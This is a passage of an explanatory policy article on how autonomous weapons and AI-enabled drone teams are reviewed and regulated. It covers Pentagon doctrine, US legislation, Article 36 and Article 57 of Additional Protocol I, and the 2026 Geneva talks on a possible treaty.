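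Other changes point towards less human involvement. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a person is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true because the chapter is about future systems. A person who monitors a large team still needs to know which member to look at.

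Congress has asked mainly for information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, covers notice of waivers under the directive and adds legal reviews to the reporting on lethal autonomous weapons. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June 2026, would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, whereas the directive is a policy that a defence secretary can change.

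The Pentagon is also changing who is responsible for testing. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one new office is expected to oversee development testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. Giving the task force all three jobs could help because the people who operate a team would learn early how it behaves, but those who want the team in service would also judge whether it is ready.

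### Reviewing a new weapon

International law has required weapons reviews for much longer. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state party to the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

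Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results. At most a few dozen states are known to carry out these reviews regularly. The article also doesn't specify what a lawyer should review when the "weapon" is a team. Even if an aircraft and its missile have each passed review, software that lets ten such aircraft divide up targets is arguably a new method of warfare that needs its own review. The same is arguably true of an update that changes how they divide them. Lawyers will depend on the testers, because they can't determine whether a team's attacks will be lawful without some idea of what the team will do.

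Faster reviews make this harder. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That is sensible for an interceptor that another service has already examined. If the same approach spread to teams, though, much would depend on whether officials counted a new teammate as a material change, as the example of the circling aircraft suggests they should.

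Article 57 of the protocol comes closer to a duty to act on a teammate's warning. It requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If aircraft 5 detects that aircraft 4 is about to hit an ambulance, and the warning reaches a commander who still has time to stop the attack, the commander must stop it. But the article doesn't require anyone to build a team whose members look for such mistakes. Without peer monitoring, fewer mistakes would become apparent, so the duty to stop an attack would arise less often.

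### The talks in Geneva

Many governments want new limits specifically for these weapons. They have negotiated mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. A group of government experts prepared "elements for an instrument". Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to spend one year turning these elements into a binding protocol.

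When the conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to the AP report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

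States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that people must keep control over decisions to kill, and that machines make it too easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. They also object that these weapons are unpredictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross contrasts them with a bullet, whose path is easy to foresee. Many of these states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a commander can't adequately predict, and would limit the targets, area and duration of use for the rest.

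Other states reply that existing law already covers the problem, a position Russia has long held. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, and commanders are responsible for breaches. The United States has also argued that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate, so a broad ban might lead to more deaths. These states have a stake in the outcome because they build the weapons, but the argument about accuracy is a serious one. For example, the software that draws no-fire zones around friendly aircraft for the C-RAM guns already does this better than a gunner would.

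The two sides agree more than the result suggests, because both accept that existing law applies. They disagree about whether a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can know enough to obey that law. A commander often can with a single missile that has a short search time. For a team of ten that shares targets and learns as it goes, the states that want new limits have the stronger argument, because a commander can hardly weigh the expected harm to civilians if testers can't predict how the team will behave.

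However, a treaty would not make such a team easier to test, and it would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and an update could quickly remove that requirement. Limits on area, duration and the number of attacks would be easier to check afterwards, because attacks leave evidence on the ground.

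Countries also differ on how much human involvement they expect. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the United States expects "appropriate levels" of human judgement, Britain expects "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context, and NATO calls for clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. A team with American, British and Australian members, like the one in the British Army's 2026 experiment, would need to agree on whose standard applied when a member of one nation's swarm flagged a member of another's.

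Like Article 36 and the directive, the mandate agreed in Geneva doesn't require members of a team to monitor one another. The negotiators could still add such a requirement before 2028, though they have spent most of their time on human control over machines. InfoCom reported that some observers and former officers think supporters of a treaty should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty now has more than 100 members, but the United States and Russia never joined either.
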